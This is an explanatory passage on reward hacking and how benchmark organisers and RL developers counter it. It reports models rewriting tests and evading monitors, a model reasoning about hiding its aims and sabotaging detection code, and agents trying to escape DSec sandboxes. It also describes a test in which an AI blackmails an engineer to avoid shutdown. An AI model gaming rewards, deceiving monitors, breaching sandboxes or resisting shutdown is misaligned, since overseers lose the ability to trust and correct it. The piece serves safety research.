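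A multiplier that falls after a wrong patch deters teams with many points more than teams with few. Suppose, for illustration, that a correct patch adds 6 points and a wrong one lowers the multiplier from 1 to 0.95. A team with 20 points on the challenge would lose 1 point if it guessed wrong, so guessing is worthwhile if the patch has more than a one-in-seven chance of being correct. A team with 60 points would lose 3, so it would need more than a one-in-three chance. A team with no points yet would lose nothing immediately, but the lower multiplier would reduce any points it earned later.

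### AgentRedBench's limits on entries

Dingeto and Leeney (2026), in *AgentRedBench*, describe a leaderboard on which the competitors are the defenders. A team submits a model or a guard, a program that checks what an agent reads, and an AI attacker writes new attacks against it in each run. The benchmark's 215 scenarios are closed, meaning that only the maintainers can see them. They run the tests and return overall results. Several rules limit how far a team can tune its entry to those scenarios:

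- A team may have at most three named entries on the leaderboard at a time.
- The maintainers hold out about a fifth of the closed scenarios, or roughly 43. Teams can ask for a separate verdict on each of the other scenarios, but never on these.
- With each major version, the held-out scenarios join the ordinary closed ones and new scenarios replace them.
- Nobody may compare results from different versions without running the entry again.

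The policy is inconsistent about whether older scenarios are kept. According to one passage, new versions never remove scenarios, but according to another, major versions retire some.

The limit of three applies only to entries on display. A team can withdraw an entry and submit another, and withdrawn entries disappear from public view. A team could work through 27 versions this way, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena, although the maintainers review each submission and take days to return a result.

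The ranking has a bigger loophole. The leaderboard shows how many ordinary tasks an agent completed, but ranks entries only by attack success rate, with the lowest first. A guard that blocked everything an agent tried to read would let no attacks through and take first place, even though the agent could no longer do its job. Elsewhere, Dingeto and Leeney describe a joint score that credits a defence only if the attack fails and the user's task succeeds. Ranking entries by that score would close the loophole.

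## Revising the reward while a model trains on it

In reinforcement learning, unlike in a contest or benchmark, the score changes the competitor. An AI model attempts a task many times, a verifier gives each attempt a number called a reward, and the training software adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The cycle then repeats with the adjusted model. The reward specification is the complete rule for turning an attempt into a reward, and it may combine tests, another model's judgment and penalties.

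OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early example of a faulty specification. The researchers wanted an AI agent to finish the boat race in the game CoastRunners, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored about 20% more than human players.

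### How an exploit becomes a habit

Many training methods compare several attempts at the same task. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then makes attempts with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. Suppose one of four attempts passes, by an exploit, and earns 1. The average is 0.25, so the exploit gets +0.75 and the three honest failures get −0.25 each. This exploit would have inflated one score on a benchmark, but in training it makes the model more likely to use the exploit again.

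A patch that catches only some exploits favours those it misses. Suppose a model starts with 94% honest attempts, of which 40% pass. It uses exploit A in 4% of attempts and exploit B in 2%, and both always pass. After each round of training, the share of each approach changes in proportion to the average reward it earned. The table compares training without a patch and training in which A earns nothing:

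| Round | Honest, no patch | A, no patch | B, no patch | Honest, A patched | A, A patched | B, A patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 94% | 4% | 2% | 94% | 4% | 2% |
| 1 | 86% | 9% | 5% | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| 3 | 50% | 33% | 17% | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| 5 | 14% | 57% | 29% | 32% | 0% | 68% |

The patch slows the spread of exploits, but by round five the model uses B more than twice as often as it would have without the patch. A larger penalty for A would not help, because the chance of catching B (d in the payoff model) is still zero. The example assumes honest attempts never improve. If the model quickly learned to do the task properly, B would lose most of its advantage, so exploits are most likely to take over on tasks the model can't yet do.

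Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, observed this selection in real training. In one small experiment, a model answered questions such as what colour a banana is. The reward specification mistakenly gave a bonus for the words "actually", "exactly", "quite" and "indeed". A monitor, a program that flags exploits, recognised all of these words except "indeed". When the researchers penalised flagged answers, the model learned to say "indeed" consistently.

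A larger experiment trained Qwen3-8B to combine a list of numbers to reach a target. The model returned one program containing its answer and another that tested the answer, and it earned full reward if the first passed the second. In 2.0% of attempts at the start of training, it replaced the test with one that always passed, and in another 1.6% it removed the check on which numbers it could use. Without intervention, it came to replace the test in most attempts. The monitor could detect only replaced tests. When the researchers penalised these, the model stopped replacing the test but removed the check in about 26% of attempts, and changing the size of the penalty made little difference. Anyone relying on the monitor would have thought the model was honest.

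Ward and colleagues propose a remedy that leaves the reward unchanged. They add two sets of artificial neurons to the model and let attempts flagged by a monitor change only one set, which they delete after training. In the Qwen3-8B experiment, this cut exploitation almost to zero, including the kinds that the monitor could not detect. The model gets no extra reward for evading the monitor, because the monitor doesn't affect the reward. But the reinforcement-learning experiments used models far smaller than today's leading ones.

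Penalising the visible signs of an exploit can also teach a model to hide it. Partly for this reason, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, try to predict before training begins when exploits will take over. Their simulator learns from smaller training runs and compares schedules for the same tasks. It found schedules that let training run 96.6% longer without reward hacking.

### Errors that training can and cannot absorb

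A verifier doesn't have to be perfect. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, describes a study in which training still worked, sometimes more slowly, when the verifier gave wrong verdicts on up to 40% of questions, chosen at random. But one model's training collapsed at 30%. Exploitable errors are more dangerous because they reward the same behaviour every time. In another study, a model discovered outputs that the judge wrongly accepted, 88% of which were empty, and training collapsed in five of ten runs.

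*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that collecting more verdicts from the same verifier doesn't reveal that it accepts wrong answers. Suppose a verifier accepts 1,000 answers. The training record looks the same whether all of them are correct or 200 are exploits. A detector that uses only this record will either raise a false alarm in the first case or miss the exploits in the second. The organiser needs an independent check, such as a stricter test. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends testing a verifier before training on it, to find wrong answers that it accepts. The paper uses a stricter verifier for comparison.

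Exploits can also enter through earlier training data. Developers often train a model on another model's solutions before they begin reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) found that a model could learn reward hacking when as little as 1% of these solutions contained it. Reinforcement learning then made the hacking more common and spread it to other kinds of tasks.

### When reward hacking spreads to other behaviour

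*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) tested whether learning to exploit programming tasks changes how a model behaves elsewhere. Researchers at Anthropic began with a model that had not yet had safety training. They told it about ways to cheat, either through invented documents or through its instructions, and then trained it on real Anthropic programming tasks that they knew were vulnerable. One exploit made the program exit with a success signal before any test could fail.

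The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked about its goals, it reasoned in half of its responses about how to appear safe while hiding other aims. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when a narrow bad habit leads to broad misbehaviour. One explanation is that models already associate cheating with other bad behaviour, so training that reinforces one also reinforces the other.

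The researchers compared several remedies:

| Remedy | Did the model still exploit the tasks? | Effect on other misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing the exploits | No | Effective |
| Standard safety training on chats | Yes | Effective in chats, but misbehaviour persisted when the model worked as an agent |
| More varied safety training | Yes | Effective for agents too |
| Changing the training prompt | Yes, in over 99% of attempts | Reduced it by 75–90% |

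The last remedy, inoculation prompting, adds a line to the model's instructions during training saying that reward hacking is acceptable there. Developers remove the line after training. The model then learns reward hacking as permitted behaviour, which apparently weakens the link between hacking and other misbehaviour. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) had already tested the idea on models that learned from examples of hacked programs.

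*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) repeated the central experiment with another company's model, Llama-3.3-70B. Jose and Stastny gave the model 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, along with hints about the exploits. Misbehaviour rose as the model learned to cheat, but did not rise in runs where it never learned to. Inoculation prompting and training on a version of the tasks without the vulnerabilities each kept misbehaviour close to the level in those runs.

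They also tried to give the model the same permission in advance, using about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, but after reinforcement learning it misbehaved more than models that had learned to cheat without the documents. Its combined misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. An organiser can't assume that a model's stated attitude to an exploit will determine what it learns from using the exploit.

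In both experiments, the researchers told the model how to cheat, so the results show what can happen once a model learns to cheat, but not how often ordinary training teaches models to cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that producing reward hacking through reinforcement learning was harder than expected, even with about 750 programming problems and 26 types of exploit. In its other experiments, reward hacking spread between problems much more readily in GPT-OSS models than in Qwen 3 models.

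The evidence for inoculation prompting is mixed too. Jose and Stastny note that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit. In Ward and colleagues' number task, inoculation reduced cheating after training but did not eliminate it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites research suggesting that some of the benefit comes from using any fixed prompt in training, and that statements worded like the training prompt can later bring the misbehaviour back, even if they mean the opposite. Anthropic has nevertheless used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

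Even when inoculation works, the model earns reward without doing the task. Preventing the exploits is the only remedy in the table that also keeps the reward tied to doing the task.

### Maintaining a training environment

A training environment consists of a task, the files and tools a model can use, and a verifier. Removing one exploit still lets the others become more common, as in the example with A and B. Closing a whole channel is therefore safer than closing a single route, as it is on a benchmark.

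*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Xiaomi on its models of that name, describes how Xiaomi's engineers maintained the models' environments. In early experiments, models often looked up existing fixes, as agents had done on SWE-bench.

Before training, the engineers removed later commits, build logs, leftover solutions and other files that might reveal an answer. They cut off network access and told the models not to retrieve existing solutions. They then ran a "hack agent", much like the hacker in the hacker-fixer loop, which found many routes they had missed. They kept repairing the environments until the agent could not exploit any of them.

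A model may still find exploits that the hack agent missed, especially as training makes it more capable. The engineers therefore audited attempts throughout training and used the results to improve the environments. On many programming tasks, an AI grader also compared all the attempts in a group and set the reward to zero when it confirmed that one had used a leaked or outside answer.

The correction also changes the other attempts' rewards relative to the average. Suppose two of four attempts pass, one honestly and one by copying. Without the correction, the average reward is 0.5 and both passing attempts get +0.5. If the copied solution gets a reward of zero, the average falls to 0.25, so the honest attempt gets +0.75 and the copied one gets −0.25.

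Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training. This is encouraging, but the figure excludes any exploits the grader missed, which are the ones a partial penalty favours. Each round used about 25,000 attempts, so a 1% rate would mean about 250 confirmed hacks per round. Xiaomi did not report a comparison without the hack agent, so the agent's contribution to the low rate is unclear.

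The grader also addressed behaviour less serious than copying. Models trained without it increasingly hid errors, relaxed checks and added code for situations not mentioned in the task, to try to pass more tests. The grader ranked the passing solutions and gave more credit to the better ones. Models trained with it tended to make smaller changes that stayed within the request.

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, has had to protect the software that runs its environments. In *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that runs about three million sandboxes, or isolated environments, per day on one group of machines. Agents searched the system's internal logs for answers and sent forged requests to its control software. Some tried to replace the program that runs commands, which would have let them bypass checks.

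After the engineers restricted access to files and communication channels, one agent tried to bypass the restriction by swapping the contents of two files. The attempt corrupted the file system and forced it to shut down. Other agents scanned the network for copies of reference solutions or fetched code through services meant for installing software.

DSec now limits which files and channels an agent's programs can use, even when the agent has full administrative rights inside its sandbox. Each task has its own list of permitted network services, which the training software can change between stages. An agent may need to install software at the start, for example, but not afterwards. The accounts that build environments are separate from those that agents use, and the engineers delete leftover data before training so that answers don't carry over.

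Huang and colleagues monitor agents' behaviour and keep adding restrictions as models change. They acknowledge that these controls solve only part of the problem and give no measurements of how much reward hacking the controls prevent. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report on a model trained with DSec, says that agents still frequently attempt reward hacking.

A third developer's report, *IQuest-Q1* (2026), describes similar preparation and auditing. Its system notifies the agent when it blocks an action, so the agent can continue without the forbidden resource. The developers exclude confirmed hacks from training instead of giving them zero reward, so training neither encourages nor discourages them. Undetected hacks still earn reward, as they do when developers penalize confirmed hacks.

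### Refreshing a learned reward

No program can reliably grade a short story or a counselling session. For such tasks, developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer. The model being trained on those predictions can then exploit errors in them.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured this effect in 2022. Human judgments were expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model in their place and trained other reward models to imitate its choices. As training raised the imitation's score, quality according to the original model first rose and then fell. This is reward over-optimisation. When the researchers chose the best of several answers instead of training the main model, the change in quality followed the formula

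change in quality = d(α − βd).

Here d measures how far optimisation has moved the answers from those of the original model (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The constant α describes the initial benefit, and β describes how quickly errors in the reward model reduce it. If α is 2 and β is 0.5, the gain peaks at 2 when d is 2 and disappears when d reaches 4. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with the formula d(α − β log d).

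Larger reward models and more preference data gave better results. A penalty for moving away from the original model did not improve the trade-off and acted much like stopping training early. An organiser who uses a fixed reward model therefore needs a separate measure of quality to know when to stop.

One alternative is to retrain the reward model on the main model's latest answers. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) did this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, again using a large reward model in place of people. Over-optimisation decreased, but most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. The best approach kept the preference data from every round and restarted the main model from its original state each time. Models that continued from their previous state often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation,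 so correcting the reward may not undo behaviour that a model has already learned. These experiments used small models, but they give organisers a reason to save earlier versions.

Baldo and colleagues found that a retrained reward model could be exploited in new ways. They trained a model to write a counsellor's replies, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The reward kept rising while the model's score on MindEval, a separate counselling benchmark, began to fall. By the end, about 60% of replies started with "Okay". In a creative-writing version of the experiment, almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt.

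The researchers then listed the habits that the reward model seemed to favour and added about 15,000 comparisons that marked them as worse. The reward model's overall accuracy barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained the counselling model again, it over-optimised the new reward too, mostly through different habits.

Updating penalties during training worked better. Every five steps, another AI model read 32 recent replies and could propose a penalty for a habit that the reward model seemed to favour. A judge then applied all current penalties to every reply, and the system dropped any penalty that no longer fit the sampled replies. Near the end of training, the counselling model scored 3.84 on MindEval, compared with 3.39 without the penalties. The model that proposed the penalties also judged the benchmark, but a different judge found a similar gap, 4.05 to 3.59.

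The penalties used by Ward and colleagues only shifted cheating to an exploit that their unchanging monitor didn't detect. This system, by contrast, could add a penalty when a new habit appeared. But it had to detect the habit first, and by then the model had begun to learn it. Some of the most common habits never disappeared completely.

*CoRe* (2026) continually retrains a reward model on a video generator's latest output. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, supports updating the evaluator and the model together, but warns that the two may settle on a form of reward hacking that the evaluator can't detect.

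### Training on cases like the test

An organiser may also respond to a bad test result by training the model on similar cases. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas, including one in which an AI agent could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials across three such tests.

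The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses in which it behaved well. This reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons for the choice reduced it to about 3%, and using a larger set of these responses reduced it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. It also made the original test less useful, because a good result was no longer evidence that the model would behave well elsewhere.

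A different set of examples worked better. In these, the model advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma, so the model itself had no opportunity to misbehave. Training on this set matched the best result on the original test with about 1/28 as much text, and the model also did better on an older version of the audit.

The quality of the answers mattered a lot. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

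Anthropic's released models showed a similar difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never chose blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas. The two models differ in other ways, so the controlled experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that better examples would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it. Developers would still have to repair those environments.
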